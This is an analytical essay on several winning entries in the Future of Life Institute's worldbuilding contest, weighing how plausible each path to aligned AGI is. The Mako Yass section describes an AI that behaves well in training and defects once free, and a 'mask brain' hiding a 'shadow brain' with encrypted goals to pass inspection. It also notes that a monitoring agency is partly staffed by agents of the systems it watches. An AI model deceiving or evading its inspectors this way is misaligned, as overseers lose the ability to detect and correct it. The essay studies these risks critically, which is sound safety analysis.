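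5. In 2038 American and Chinese military AI systems in the South China Sea react to each other's ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending ever more aggressive deployments. For about a day each country thinks the other is invading, until high-level talks end this "Flash Crash War".
6. In 2040 the superpowers adopt the Delhi Accords. They merge the top AI laboratories into one international Alignment Project and suppress advanced research outside it.

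BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, adds in its notes on the entry that the clash sinks a few ships. Either way, the clash is small enough to comply with FLI's rule against major wars.

Under the Accords, governments nationalise chip factories and large computing clusters, following the model of controls on uranium and missiles. They also cap inequality and the pace of economic growth. People can still use weaker AI through supervised online access. By 2045, the contest's last year, Wagner's world has a good arrangement for working on alignment but has not yet solved it. The most advanced systems are still in secure laboratories, and research teams are still looking for flaws in one another's methods.

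### Why anyone in power would agree

Automating paperwork is a good first step for Wagner's story because it doesn't look like a transfer of power. The central government asks for it, and the more daring experiments happen in single provinces, where Beijing could presumably reverse them. Wagner writes that the process starts "accidentally", which makes the story more believable, because a government that had foreseen the result might have refused. By 2045 the provinces have much more freedom, and the Communist Party's Central Committee consists mainly of provincial governors. Wagner doesn't explain why Beijing allowed this once it could see where the reforms were heading.

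The American reform is harder to believe, and Wagner gave the reason in the interview. He said that as a student he would have welcomed a technology that made satellites so easy to design that the world needed far fewer aerospace engineers, but now that he is an aerospace engineer, he would petition his senator against it. People who can see in advance that they will lose from a change fight it, even if society as a whole would gain. Members of Congress could see at once that futarchy would take away most of their power.

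Wagner's claim that one reform eases the next has the same weakness. A market can forecast that the country would do better without the electoral college, but abolishing it would take a constitutional amendment, which needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Some states benefit from the present system, and their politicians might vote no even if they believed the forecast.

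Wagner's world also has many charter cities, which get around incumbents because they have partial legal independence and can try out new rules. He argues in the essay's introduction that people who want better institutions put too much effort into reforming prestigious ones from within, and should also support small, radical experiments outside them. He cites Próspera in Honduras as a real example. But a charter city depends on a national government's permission, which a later government can withdraw. The Honduran Congress voted to repeal the law behind such zones in April 2022, the month the contest closed, and the country's Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 2024.

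### Whether growth spreads good institutions

Countries copy each other's successes, but they have to recognise them first. If a province with AI-set taxes grows two percentage points faster than its neighbour, it could take years to tell whether the cause was the taxes or something else, such as a new port or a younger population.

Hanson invented futarchy and isn't pessimistic about it, but in his blog post *Futarchy Futurism* he predicts mostly gradual adoption, because people doubt that a new method will work for them until they see it work in a case close to their own. Each new area also needs its own version of the method, and a Chinese province adjusting its tax rates is very different from the United States Congress.

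The record so far fits Hanson's prediction better than Wagner's story. Hanson's examples on the podcast Crazy Wisdom included a company that made hiring and product decisions with prediction markets in the 1980s, several cryptocurrency organisations, and a government agency in India that quietly adopted the idea. Whatever their results, they weren't widely copied, and the Tony Blair Institute acknowledges that futarchy isn't widely used. One reader of Wagner's essay pointed to Vaintrob's *Issues with Futarchy* (2021), which advised the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good, not to spend resources promoting futarchy.

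Even if countries copy reforms quickly, rivals who want growth will copy whatever raises growth, and wisdom about AI may not do that. A reform that made a government slower to deploy risky systems would probably put it at a short-term disadvantage, so its competitors would have a reason not to copy it. Something like this happens in Wagner's own story, where the rivalry that spreads better institutions also drives armies to adopt AI too fast. He describes both as arms races. The Delhi Accords then cap growth to reduce geopolitical competition, which would weaken the rivalry that spread the reforms.

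### Whether better decisions arrive in time

According to the essay's summary, better institutions enable governments to recognise the threat from misaligned AI. In the timeline, however, governments have been improving for years by the 2030s and still deploy one system after another without considering alignment. They change their minds only after the Flash Crash War. The reforms matter afterwards, when the world responds firmly instead of repeating its confused response to Covid-19. This smaller role for the reforms is more believable than the one in the summary.

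It also makes the story depend on when the war happens. The war requires only military AI and two tense rivals, so it could have come in 2028, before most countries had reformed. On Wagner's theory, those countries would then have handled it badly. For his story to work, the war must come after better institutions have spread but while there is still time before AI far surpasses people. In his account, the world centralises its AI research "a few years" before anyone discovers truly superhuman designs, which he calls fortunate.

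None of the eight answers gives a date for AGI. FLI's rules require it by 2040, the year of the Accords, so in this world governments improve before AGI but agree on how to control it only at about the time it arrives, or later. Wagner concedes in the essay's introduction that better governance takes so long that it might help a great deal in 2070 but not by 2030. Yet his story moves from the first local trials to a binding agreement between superpowers in 16 years. Ranked-choice voting, which he praised in the interview and his own city in Colorado had recently adopted, is a far smaller change, but so far only some American cities and states use it.

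The step from the war to the Alignment Project needs more explanation too. The Flash Crash War started because several automated systems interacted too quickly, as in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, and Wagner notes that this wasn't strictly misalignment. The obvious lesson would be to keep AI away from military decisions, but in his account prediction markets and AI-assisted analysts quickly identify alignment as the problem instead. Markets are badly suited to this question because nobody can collect on a correct bet that humanity will die out. Another problem, raised by a commenter on the Future of Life Institute's announcement, is that long-range bets tie up money for years, so few sensible people make them.

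Wagner gives the superpowers a much stronger reason to sign. He borrows the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose a society's rules without knowing what place they will have in it. Because AI is changing everything so quickly, no country can tell whether it will end up ahead, so each has a reason to accept limits on whoever does. This argument is the reverse of the aerospace engineer's case, and it explains why potential opponents give way. It works best when the powers are roughly level, as FLI's rules require. A government that believed its own laboratory was two years ahead would be harder to persuade, and the owners of chip factories would know exactly what nationalisation would cost them.

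### The four checks, and thirteen years without a date

Wagner's answers easily pass the check on stated causes, since he presents nearly every step as a result of the one before it. The order of events is also mostly fixed, though the war could have come earlier. The result on resistance is mixed, because he explains why governments accept the Accords but not why legislators give up their power. The last check, on statistics, can't be applied because the eight answers contain no yearly figures. It would have been especially useful to include the difference in growth between places that adopted the reforms and places that didn't, so that readers could judge whether the advantage was large enough for rivals to notice and copy.

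The chain of events is clear in the essay, and Wagner said in the interview that he had also tried to show it in the mural, as a story in three acts: free experimentation, the war and the Accords, and the hopeful world that follows. But the essay has no dated events between 2024 and 2038. In those 13 years the reforms spread from a few Chinese provinces to most of the world, which is the hardest part of the story to believe. A complete timeline would need at least 26 events for the same period. FLI's requirement could have helped here, because an author who has to fill in 2029 and 2030 must decide which country copies China first and how its parliament reacts.

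Wagner doesn't seem to have thought of the timeline as the place to make his argument. For the essay, he selected the passages of the entry he considered most relevant, all of them prompt answers. He mentioned the timeline and the short stories as something for readers who wanted more of the "sci-fi utopian flavor" of daily life.

### An effortless revolution

Wagner knew that the spread of the reforms was the weak point. In the comments on the Future of Life Institute's announcement, he replied to the critic who had wanted FLI to mark down convenient assumptions, and admitted that his story made the adoption of prediction markets and other new institutions sound "effortless and inevitable". He thought better governance was achievable but "a bit of a longshot", and that it would happen only if a lot of people worked hard for it. He hoped to inspire that work, and felt that this "somehow mitigates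 the sin of unrealism".

Wagner ends the essay with a caution. He wrote that humanity "lucks out" in his story and that he doesn't expect such luck in the real world. He thought even his cooperative civilisation might fail to align a superintelligent AI on a short schedule. He asked readers not to treat any contest entry as evidence that alignment will work itself out.

An unlikely story can motivate people. Earlier in the same comments, a defender of the contest, apparently Wagner, compared such stories to a space company's plan to build a private rocket, pay for a bigger one by carrying cargo for NASA, launch a satellite internet network and spend the profits on settling Mars. The plan sounds absurd, but each stage funds the next, and an engineer who likes it knows what to build first.

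Wagner's story gives reformers less guidance, because the revolution in government starts by accident and spreads through competition. He does describe the early work in his note of caution, where he writes that ideas like futarchy need people who will persuade organisations to try them, find uses in which they clearly succeed, and then expand them. He could have made each of these steps a dated event in the 2020s, involving a named organisation that at first refused.

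## Mako Yass's first-prize entry and the doubts its author published separately

Jackson Wagner ended his essay with a short caution about his own story. Mako Yass, who won first prize with an entry he wrote alone, published a long appendix listing the entry's errors and jokes and the ways its central plan could fail. In a comment on Wagner's guide to the finalists, Yass recommended the appendix to readers who wanted to see his proposals "in brighter and harsher light".

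Yass lives in Auckland and has a background in programming and analytic philosophy. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast, he said he entered mainly because other people were calling the contest's requirements impossible. He thought their argument was good but had gaps.

### The world of "To Light"

In Yass's world, which the podcast calls "To Light", most human diseases have disappeared by 2045. AI has designed Brightmoss, a living organism that comes in a pill, stays in the body and greatly extends life. Drones shaped like doves deliver it for free. Yass conceded in the interview that real life extension would probably take more than one medicine.

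People can also choose "tempering", which moves a mind, with its memories and personality, into a tougher form that doesn't age. Yass doesn't describe the method because he thinks nobody can know it yet. Some people move to the Cliques, enormous structures around the sun laid out so that a vast number of people can take part in one conversation with only short delays. Every human owns an equal share of humanity's future resources. The AGI behind these changes has merged with the population, and Yass calls what remains of it "Peace", a force that reconciles what different people want.

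### From a frightening answer to a world alliance

Yass expects AGI to be dangerous by default. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to behave well in training, since that is how it gets released, so its developers can learn little from good behaviour. His example is a system whose goal is to maximise the number of tetrahedral shapes in the world. It does what people expect in the laboratory and stops once it knows it is free. Yass doubted that abstract arguments like this would make governments cooperate, so in his plan researchers frighten them with evidence.

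Safety researchers first build an open-source toolkit for questioning AI systems. Companies close to AGI coordinate through a "Human Alignment Taskforce" before governments get involved. Researchers question a new AGI before its release and find that it expects humanity to die out. They take this finding to world leaders, who halt the arms race and form the Allied World for Strong Artificial Intelligence (AWSAI). The alliance produces a safe AGI, and Brightmoss follows.

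Yass named the central step a "demonstration of cataclysmic trajectory", or "demoncatting". Although the podcast's host said "catastrophic", Yass asked people to avoid that word because a cataclysmic change could also be very good, and he feared that leaders would learn to forbid every large change forever.

### How the questioning works

The AI doesn't store its knowledge in English, so researchers have to decode it. Yass assumes the knowledge consists of symbols joined by relations, and that the pattern of relations reveals what the symbols mean. Suppose A and C are both kinds of B, and A is above C. A could be the sky, C the ocean and B blue things, but A could equally be a bird, C a fish and B animals. Each further relation rules out some readings, and Yass expects that only one will fit once the pattern is large enough.

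Mathematically, this means finding a small network of known facts inside a much larger one. Researchers looking for *k* concepts among *n* symbols can match them in *n*(*n* − 1)…(*n* − *k* + 1) ways. Ten concepts and a thousand symbols give about 10³⁰ possible matches, and researchers would also have to work out what the relations mean. No known method solves every such problem quickly. Yass would start with landmarks that are easy to recognise, such as mathematical theories.

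Researchers then look for the process the AI uses to query its own knowledge, and insert their questions into it. Yass told the Future of Life Institute that the AI wouldn't know anyone else was asking, so it would answer as truthfully as it answers itself. He wants to bypass the parts that handle language because deception is most likely there.

His simplest question is whether anything like humans would still be walking around an earth-like environment in 100 years if the AI had free, unmonitored internet access. He also drafted a chemical definition, based on calcium carbonate in the shape of a skeleton, in case the AI has no usable concept of "human". Human bone is mostly calcium phosphate, so this definition might not match anyone. But this version starts with the question of how many such "humans" exist today, and an answer near zero would expose the mistake. Another question is whether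 the Earth will lose most of its mass in the next thousand years, which could mean that something had mined it.

The Future of Life Institute's summary of the episode describes tests that reveal the "true intentions and expectations" of AI systems before release. Yass claims much less in the appendix, where he writes that the method can't reliably test for alignment and that he had to edit his entry because it accidentally implied otherwise. The tests can produce evidence that a system is dangerous, but they do little to show that it is safe.

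Yass's story needs only one frightening answer, because the answer's purpose is to bring governments together. The safe AGI has to come from somewhere else, and this is the least explained part of the path. The podcast's host describes the world's best thinkers working on it in secure virtual spaces and adds that Yass "imagines us succeeding". In the interview, Yass said that a system far more intelligent than people but with no desire for power could help to build an aligned one. Such a system would be an exception to his expectation that capable systems seek power.

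### Who agrees, and what happens to those who refuse

Yass admitted in the interview that organisations don't always look for danger in their AI systems, even though a misaligned AI would kill its developers too. When the host asked what would encourage researchers to look, Yass said he wasn't sure and suggested a great deal of public money for alignment programmes inside every AI research organisation. The Taskforce has the same weakness. Yass describes it as including "(hopefully) all" the companies approaching AGI, but a company that stayed out could build an AGI without questioning it.

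Governments agree because they are afraid. Yass wants researchers to be able to tell leaders that the leaders themselves might be dead by the end of the year, and to point to an existing machine as proof. Officials in a rival government such as China's could suspect that an American translation of an American AI's thoughts was a trick to make them stop their own research. The toolkit is open source, so they could check the result, but only if the Americans gave them access to the AI. The demonstration would also prove that somebody had built an extraordinarily powerful machine, which might make other governments want one.

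Yass hopes that virtual reality will help prevent an arms race. By 2037 in his world, the average user spends almost 90% of their waking hours in it, wearing a headset the size of ordinary glasses, and can meet people from other organisations as easily as colleagues. He suggested to the Future of Life Institute that an arms race might then be impossible. The Pugwash conferences offer limited support for this idea. American and Soviet scientists met there from 1957 onwards and helped to prepare arms-control treaties, but both countries kept building warheads for decades.

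Every advanced AI research institution in the world must join AWSAI, including those that could build AGI but claim to be working on something less powerful. Yass calls for an "unbreakable" moratorium on unjustifiably risky work, but neither the interview nor the appendix explains what happens to a laboratory or country that breaks it.

A separate short story is about people who refuse Brightmoss. They live in "screenless retreat" communities and call the pill "Apophys" after a flesh-eating fungus. In his comment on Wagner's guide, Yass traced the rumour behind this name partly to early civilian analyses, which followed the first, illegal distribution of Brightmoss and were later debunked. Nobody forces these people to take the pill, but they age and die, which Yass considers a tragedy. He told the podcast that probably very few people live this way. Their refusal mostly harms themselves,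 whereas a laboratory that refused to join AWSAI could endanger everyone.

### An AI that hides from its inspectors

Yass's most serious worry is that an AI could rearrange its own mind to pass inspection. He imagines a large "mask brain" that sincerely believes it has a duty to humanity, and a small "shadow brain" that keeps the original goal and waits. Researchers who question the mask get sincere answers, because the mask doesn't know about the shadow's plan. The shadow could encrypt its beliefs, so anyone sampling the AI's thoughts at random would almost always find the mask.

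He also argues that developers couldn't prevent this by keeping the AI ignorant of people. His argument uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of the principle that simpler explanations are more probable. It treats each explanation as a computer program that generates what the AI observes, and gives a program of *L* bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so a program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight.

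An AI that had seen only its own data centre could suppose that the building had always existed, but it would need a long description of the machinery. It could instead suppose that simple physical laws led to life, and life to engineers. That history has more events but can be described by a shorter program, even with the extra bits needed to locate the data centre in the universe. The AI would conclude that it probably has makers, who may be watching. No machine can perform Solomonoff induction exactly, but an AI trained on human writing wouldn't need it to reach this conclusion, because it would already have read about people.

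Yass noticed the problem before he submitted his entry. He set it aside to finish the work, hoping that an AGI might sometimes fail to think of the trick. In the appendix, he doubts whether that hope is reasonable. He considers making the mask believe it has escaped, so that the shadow reveals itself, but thinks this would almost certainly fail because the AI could test the claim by attempting a calculation that only a vastly larger computer could complete.

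A better idea is to question the AI after it learns to reason but before it realises that it has makers or needs to disguise itself. This would leave very little time, because the researchers' questions are about humans and the internet. An AI that can answer them already knows that people exist, and it might soon suspect that they are inspecting it. The demonstration could still work, but nobody could count on it.

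### The other doubts

The appendix also corrects or questions many smaller parts of the entry. The table sets out the doubts that affect particular events or technologies.

| Doubt | Step it affects | Does the step survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI may hide its goals behind a mask | The demonstration | Only if some AGIs don't, or researchers question them early enough |
| People may not be able to read the AI's knowledge | Decoding | Unknown, and the demonstration depends on it |
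| Simple questions can't tell a good upheaval from a bad one | The leaders' response | Yes, as a reason to pause and investigate |
| Openness about AI would expose all other secret technology research | The founding of AWSAI | Perhaps, but governments would have to reveal weapons programmes |
| Delegates wouldn't settle in a week how to combine everyone's wishes | AWSAI's bargaining convention | The agreement might, but the week doesn't |
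| A few people may want to cause suffering or kill everyone | Including everyone's wishes in that agreement | Only with exceptions |
| Drone defences should misfire at most about ten times | The figure of 593 birds killed | The defences do, but the figure doesn't |
| Free tempering shouldn't take more than four years | The release of tempering | Yes, at an earlier date |
| People in space may not treat the Earth as sacred | Their promise never to block its sunlight | Uncertain, but little depends on it |
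| Apple's headset may be less sharp than the entry claims | The spread of virtual reality | Yes, perhaps with a later model |
| Winches could strangle people | Robots that make arrests | Yes, without the winches |
| Fictional characters may be conscious | The end of the story in 2045 | Yes, though Yass no longer treats it as just a joke |

Most of the doubts that Yass can resolve concern technologies or the years after AGI. The doubts about masks and decoding are much harder to resolve, and they affect the step that must succeed before AWSAI can exist. Yass noticed the doubt about secrecy only just before the deadline. A government that agreed to inspections of its AI research would end up opening its military laboratories as well, which is a major drawback of joining AWSAI.

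### The four checks

Yass's path states its causes well. The demonstration leads to AWSAI, which leads to a safe AGI, which leads to the new medicine. The second step is the weakest, because an alliance of capable people is supposed to solve alignment, with no explanation of how. These events also have to happen in that order, though the drone defences and the arrest robots could move by several years.

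He gives the holdouts a believable motive, but neither the interview nor the appendix includes a laboratory or government that resists AWSAI and then gives way. Fear of extinction is a good reason to join, but it may not be enough for a government that doubts the evidence or has weapons to hide.

The two statistics he discusses concern the same subjects as events in the timeline. If headsets become as light as glasses, people may well wear them nearly all day, and drone defences over cities will probably hit some birds. The exact figure of 593, however, is a joke.

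### What the dated version leaves out

A timeline gives a single history, so its author presents every event as something that happened. Yass's path requires at least six things to go right: the AI's knowledge has to be readable, researchers have to decode it, the AI must not hide its goals, leaders have to believe the result, rivals have to join, and AWSAI has to solve alignment. If each had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole path would have about a 26% chance. The 80% is only an illustration, since Yass doesn't estimate these probabilities, even in the appendix. He does say there that the demonstration needs to work only "some of the time", but the timeline lists it as a dated event and leaves out that qualification.

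Yass thought the first very powerful AI might be good at materials science, construction and logistics but unable to understand or improve itself. He included this one alternative future by adding such a system, OraPlan, to the same history as the AGI. Readers can learn from the entry what OraPlan does, but not that it represents an alternative to the AGI. For the most important branch, in which leaders see the evidence and do nothing, the appendix contains only an invitation to "come back and talk to me again".

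A dated event in a timeline may reveal little about its author's beliefs. In Yass's entry, delegates to the bargaining convention agree in a week. He didn't expect this, and he laughed whenever he reread the line, but he feared that predicting endless argument would help to cause it. Argument would be hard to avoid because each group would have a reason to prefer the rule that favoured it. Suppose that one plan gives two groups benefits of 4 and 4, and another gives them 9 and 1. A rule that adds the benefits chooses the second plan, by 10 to 8. A rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 multiplies them and chooses the first, by 16 to 9.

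The timeline format had room for more of the reasons for failure. An entrant could describe the main danger in a single event: "The first two AGIs give reassuring answers, and researchers later discover that both were hiding their goals." The Future of Life Institute did set tight word limits elsewhere, and Yass reached the one on his stories. But he left out some of the worst risks on purpose, because he thought it irresponsible to discuss them in something written for the public. A longer timeline wouldn't have changed that, though direct questions might have. A 2026 contest included self-critique questions in its worksheet.

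Yass still found the exercise useful. He told the Future of Life Institute that before the contest he could see no solution to the geopolitical problem and had to hope that companies would do the right thing. Being asked to describe a good future led him to one possible solution, though he said there was "no guarantee" it would work. He thought more people should try backcasting from ambitious futures, a method that doesn't require an entry for every year.

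## Two entries written by teams: Core Central and Hall of Mirrors

Mako Yass worked alone, so he didn't need anyone else to agree with his history. FLI wanted people to enter in teams, and two of the winning teams worked very differently. Core Central, which won a second prize, was made by seven Cambridge researchers who divided the future among themselves and joined the pieces later. Hall of Mirrors, which won a third prize, was made by three people, but one of them supplied most of the ideas. Members of both teams explained their histories in podcast interviews, though they could easily have left out reasons that appear in the yearly timelines.

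### Seven authors in one building

Lara Mani, who works at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) on how to communicate the risk of global catastrophes, saw the contest and asked colleagues if they wanted to enter together. Several had been thinking of entering alone or in small groups. The Future of Life Institute lists five team members from CSER and three from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The AI researcher John Burden belongs to both. The two centres share a building, but Mani had rarely worked with the people on the AI side.

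Burden and the philosopher Henry Shevlin told the Future of Life Institute that the members at first worked mostly on their own parts and later figured out how to make them fit. Their meetings often turned into long, enjoyable conversations that produced no text, until they had to write to meet the deadline. Shevlin thought the world was more realistic because seven people had added their own material, which had an effect a bit like chance in real history. He called the result "a very hard world to sum up in a sentence".

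Wagner, who was competing against the team, had a different impression. In his guide to the finalists, he compared the entry to a future history in a UN report and said it felt like a "consensus optimistic baseline scenario". Both men could be right, because seven people can each keep their own part of a world but still have to agree on its general direction, and a moderate direction is the easiest to agree on.

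Burden said the team's members held very different views of the world and of what people should use AI for. Neither he nor Shevlin mentioned a vote or a member who had the final say. Mani said the team included smaller AI systems for local communities because it feared that a central system would treat every region alike. Other arguments went into the fiction. People in 2045 are still debating whether anyone can measure human wellbeing, and one of the short stories mentions campaigners who want their own local AI, even if it is less intelligent than the central one. The podcast's host guessed that such passages had grown out of the team's digressions.

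The team seems to have struggled more with hope than with disagreement. Mani laughed when the host asked about hope, because the members study disasters for a living and some had hardly ever tried to imagine a good future. She said they held back for much of the process before they relaxed.

### From AI scares to a world vote

According to CSER, AGI has existed for five years by 2045, which puts its arrival in 2040. It consists of linked systems called Cores. The chief one, Core Central, runs on the largest supercomputer ever built, underground in a part of Antarctica that no country claims. It directs other Cores for continents, regions and subjects such as health or education. These act largely on their own, because signals from the other side of the planet are slow relative to the machines' speed. Burden modelled this on the octopus, which has much of its nervous system in its arms. Most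 people never deal with a Core, only with Avatars, which CSER describes as friendly, human-like machines that work as teachers, doctors, therapists or companions.

This world's history begins with several "runaway AI scares", which lead people to study how to control AI. Funding for alignment rises steeply from the late 2020s. Researchers later build AGI based on the general pattern of connections in the human mind, rather than just scaling up today's systems. They also develop "intent analysis", a way to find out what an AI system plans to do before it acts. Over the same period, the EU becomes more like a federation, and countries in South America and Africa form similar unions that start as trading blocs.

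Governments then begin using the Cores to help run their administrations. Their citizens live better, other countries notice and join, and by 2043 every government has adopted the system. CSER's own summary describes the system's integration as only "near worldwide" in 2045. The timeline ends with countries about to vote on merging into one. Burden said this hadn't happened yet, although the podcast's introduction describes humanity as already united under a world government.

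When the host asked what one of the early scares looked like, the answer was the plot of a film by the YouTuber Tom Scott. A company builds an AI system to remove unlicensed music from the internet. The system becomes more general, realises that people also carry unlicensed music in their heads, and deletes several decades of songs from human memory. The film is a good illustration of a machine that follows its instructions too far, but such an event couldn't lead people to increase funding for alignment, as they do next in Core Central, because nobody in the film remembers that anything has gone. A scare that led to more funding would need survivors who know what happened and a reason to think that the next system could do the same.

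### Why states would give up power

In Burden's account, the world becomes more centralised because states adopt a useful administrative system that also advises their neighbours. Burden called the result "almost like an unintentional cooperation". States sign no founding treaty, and no crisis makes governments hand over power, although the Future of Life Institute's title for the episode asks what would happen if "global challenges" led to a more centralised world. The scares lead to safety research instead. Burden brings in climate change and nuclear war only as problems that a central authority could handle better, since countries acting separately tend to leave prevention to one another.

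This is a plausible way to begin. A government that would never sign away its independence might well accept better hospitals, and a leader whose neighbours are growing richer will find it hard to justify staying out. Small countries might also like a system that takes their interests into account. Jackson Wagner's entry uses a similar mechanism, in which countries copy whatever makes their rivals grow. But joining the Cores means giving up more control, because a country that copies its neighbour's tax rates still sets its own taxes, while a member of the Cores relies on a system that it shares with its rivals and doesn't control.

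Suppose two countries share a river, and the upstream one has a dam. A Core that considers both populations might release more water to the farms downstream. This could be fair, and the two countries together might be better off, but the upstream government would have less water than before it joined. It would stay only if the system gave it more in some other area, and its farmers would probably still object. Burden acknowledged that joining has losers. Historically powerful nations would drop in rank, dictators would lose unchecked power, and technology companies would ask why they couldn't build their own AGI. His answer for the companies was "proper outreach", which offers them little in return for giving up an extremely valuable product.

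The schedule is also tight. The United Nations has 193 members, so if AGI arrives in 2040 and every government has adopted it by 2043, about one country adopts it each week. Those countries would have to include the United States and China, and Burden and Shevlin didn't explain what persuades either to rely on a system that also serves the other. FLI's ground rules make this harder to explain, because they keep the US, the EU and China in an uneasy balance.

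Burden compared the final vote to the EU turning itself into a federation today. He thought most of the work would already be done because the economies were so closely tied. The EU's history is a good reason to doubt this. Its members have traded freely for decades without becoming one country. In 2016, after 43 years of membership, a majority of British voters put something else ahead of the economy and chose to leave, although most economists expected that to make Britain poorer.

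The Cores may influence the vote too. The host asked whether a Core that serves one country is loyal to it. Burden wasn't sure how to answer, but said the system was trying to nudge the world towards unity, sometimes through actions that were unpopular at first. By 2045 the system has been advising every government for two years. A yes vote would then be weak evidence that people had freely chosen to merge, since their governments' adviser had been promoting unity. Burden also raised the danger of totalitarianism, and hoped that people and AI would keep each other in check.

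The main check on the Cores in the story is the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, a UN agency with about 10,000 human staff. It watches the Cores for signs that their aims are drifting. However, an AI system founded the agency, and CSER writes that its officers include Avatars, which constantly receive instructions from the same Cores they monitor. The agency also can't make the first AGI safe, as the team acknowledged in the interview, because a system with the wrong goals would resist any attempt to change them. The first AGI's safety depends on alignment research done before 2040.

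Governments adopt the Cores because living standards are demonstrably better in the countries that have them, but people in the team's world argue about whether living standards can be measured. In the interview, this problem came up as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. For example, a school judged only by exam results will teach to the exam. The team hoped a system could avoid this by using a very large number of measures at once. That would make cheating on any one measure less useful, but it wouldn't help with goods that none of the measures capture.

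While describing how a country with the Cores would pull ahead of its neighbours, Burden remarked on the difference in power and said he was "still not sure how I feel about this part", but it stayed in the entry. Asked how she would feel about a single world government, Mani called it a nice goal for a contest about hopeful futures but said she didn't know how realistic it was.

The team could have tested the step with a method Mani already used. Her centre runs a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, in which players must make decisions as heads of state or of AI companies. Every game produces a different history. A player in the role of the American president could have refused to connect the Cores, and the others would have had to offer her something or go on without her. Mani didn't mention using the game for the entry.

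### A history that was mostly one man's

Michael Vassar once led the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety research organisation. He answered a call for collaborators, talked to several people, and got on best with Matija Franklin, a doctoral student at University College London who works on AI ethics. An old friend, Bryce Hidysmith, wrote the stories and made the art and music. Vassar told the Future of Life Institute that the project was "mostly my vision".

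Franklin's main job was to tell Vassar how strange the entry could be before readers stopped taking it seriously. The biggest event they cut was a fictional 2032 American election between Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Donald Trump. In Vassar's scenario, mainstream Democrats allow an obvious fraud that makes the comedian Jon Stewart president as a third-party candidate. Franklin thought this was too political and controversial. Vassar still thought something like it could realistically happen.

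The cut probably made the history less connected. In Hall of Mirrors the American government has become so weak that Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla and Walmart are practically the only organisations that can run large projects, and politicians mostly try to influence their own supporters instead of passing laws. Vassar saw this as the continuation of a trend, arguing that the government used up the public's trust during Covid-19 and wouldn't get the same obedience in another emergency. A stolen election would have given the later stages of that decline a date and a cause.

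He did connect other parts. The dollar collapses in the 2030s, cryptocurrency becomes much more important, and nobody can then tell how much money anyone has. Kidnappers keep the best records of people's wealth, and new companies buy these records to find investors. Most people owe more than they own. The state keeps lending to them, and the money it creates supports nearly everyone, with some loss of efficiency. A new way of settling disputes starts in prisons as MDMA therapy and spreads to everyone else once it works reliably.

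### An AGI that changes almost nothing

The world has one AGI, Siren, which DeepMind built and keeps in quarantine. It composes music and has written books on a few carefully chosen topics. DeepMind screens anyone who hears the music and keeps checking on them afterwards. Vassar described Siren's wider effect as "none by design", saying that letting it have more than the tiniest influence would end the world almost immediately.

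Narrow AI changes daily life instead. Vassar used the term for systems about as broad as GPT, the language models behind ChatGPT, but much improved. They could in theory replace every office worker, but people keep their jobs for political and personal reasons. Workers spend their days on office politics and then have sessions with an AI therapist. People live in separate media bubbles that AI keeps comfortable. The largest is Chinese and revives Confucian ideas about duty to one's parents. Vassar compared the narrow systems to the cartoon characters in *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, who talk and have personalities but hardly ever carry out a large plan. Among the AIs, only Siren could do important original mathematics or make even a small contribution to physics.

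The host attributed AGI's slow arrival to high computing costs, a shortage of experts, deliberate restrictions, and funding lost because AI had become a political issue. Vassar added that most people can't tell the narrow systems from AGI, which helps explain why almost nobody outside DeepMind funds work on AGI. The host noted that no other winning entry developed AI so slowly, but Vassar thought real progress would be slower still. He found it "extremely contrived" for AGI to come even that fast and for people to handle it well enough to survive.

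Siren satisfies the Future of Life Institute's rule about five years of AGI, and narrow AI satisfies the rule that AI is changing one sector after another. This makes the years after AGI's arrival, which were supposed to be the hardest to imagine, easy to write, because no government has to respond to AGI, no economy has to adjust to it, and no one has to agree on its goals. As Vassar described Siren, it could appear in 2031 or in 2039 without changing the date of any other event, including the fall of the dollar.

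Vassar made this choice because he believed that people couldn't safely release an AGI without thousands of years' worth of progress in philosophy, and that nobody could achieve this in 20 years, even with AI's help. On that view, a world that locks its AGI away is one of the few that could reach 2045. But he called the world "very, very unstable" because it contains even one AGI, and said it would eventually need a more permanent solution than quarantine.

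The quarantine still needs an explanation. Public confusion can keep voters from demanding an AGI, but one well-advised government could build another. China is the obvious candidate because it is by far the best-run country in Vassar's world and can pursue shared goals with great unity. Perhaps a state that values stability above all would leave AGI alone, though Vassar didn't say so. Even then, China's leaders would be trusting a foreign company to guard a machine that could end the world.

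A third team also relied on AGI being expensive. Namgyal and Hanschke write that their team's solution for regulating AGI depended on a few companies holding this costly technology under international rules. They added a disclaimer that people could still misuse the world's technologies.

By 2026 high costs had not slowed investment. The largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on AI data centres. Progress had not been slow either. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

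### Whether the teams produced connected histories

In Core Central's main story, the scares lead to research, the research to a safe AGI, and the AGI to better government, which other countries then want. Much of this story seems to come from Burden, who described the AGI's architecture and the octopus-like structure as his ideas. The team also included many separate developments, such as anti-ageing drugs, robot butlers, AI friends on Facebook and standoffs over autonomous weapons. The host called these "parallel threads", and they seem to result from letting seven people work on their own parts.

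Joining the parts at the end can remove contradictions, but it's a poor way to make one event cause another. If one member dates an anti-ageing drug to 2033 and another raises the pension age in 2030, an editor can check that the two events are compatible, but she can't easily make the drug a reason for the higher pension age, because neither author chose an event with the other's in mind. The Bristol team also left most of the joining to a final weekend, but Namgyal and Hanschke recall that its members had begun with general questions, such as whose future would be hopeful and how the world could make progress on climate change.

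Hall of Mirrors had less need to combine different theories, since Vassar already had a theory of where society was heading. He said that his basic picture had been fairly stable since the release of GPT-3 in 2020. But the causes he gave are mostly long trends, some of which he traced back to the 1940s. A trend can explain why public trust keeps falling, but not why a particular event happens in 2034 rather than 2029. So Vassar's strong theory didn't automatically produce a connected sequence of events, which Core Central achieved for its main story even though its seven authors had different theories.

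The order of events is more fixed in Core Central than in Hall of Mirrors. Governments can't adopt the Cores before someone builds them, and a vote on merging would make little sense before the countries had grown closer. The butlers and the drugs could arrive several years earlier or later. In Hall of Mirrors, the dollar has to fall before crypto takes over its role, but the changes in education could come at almost any time.

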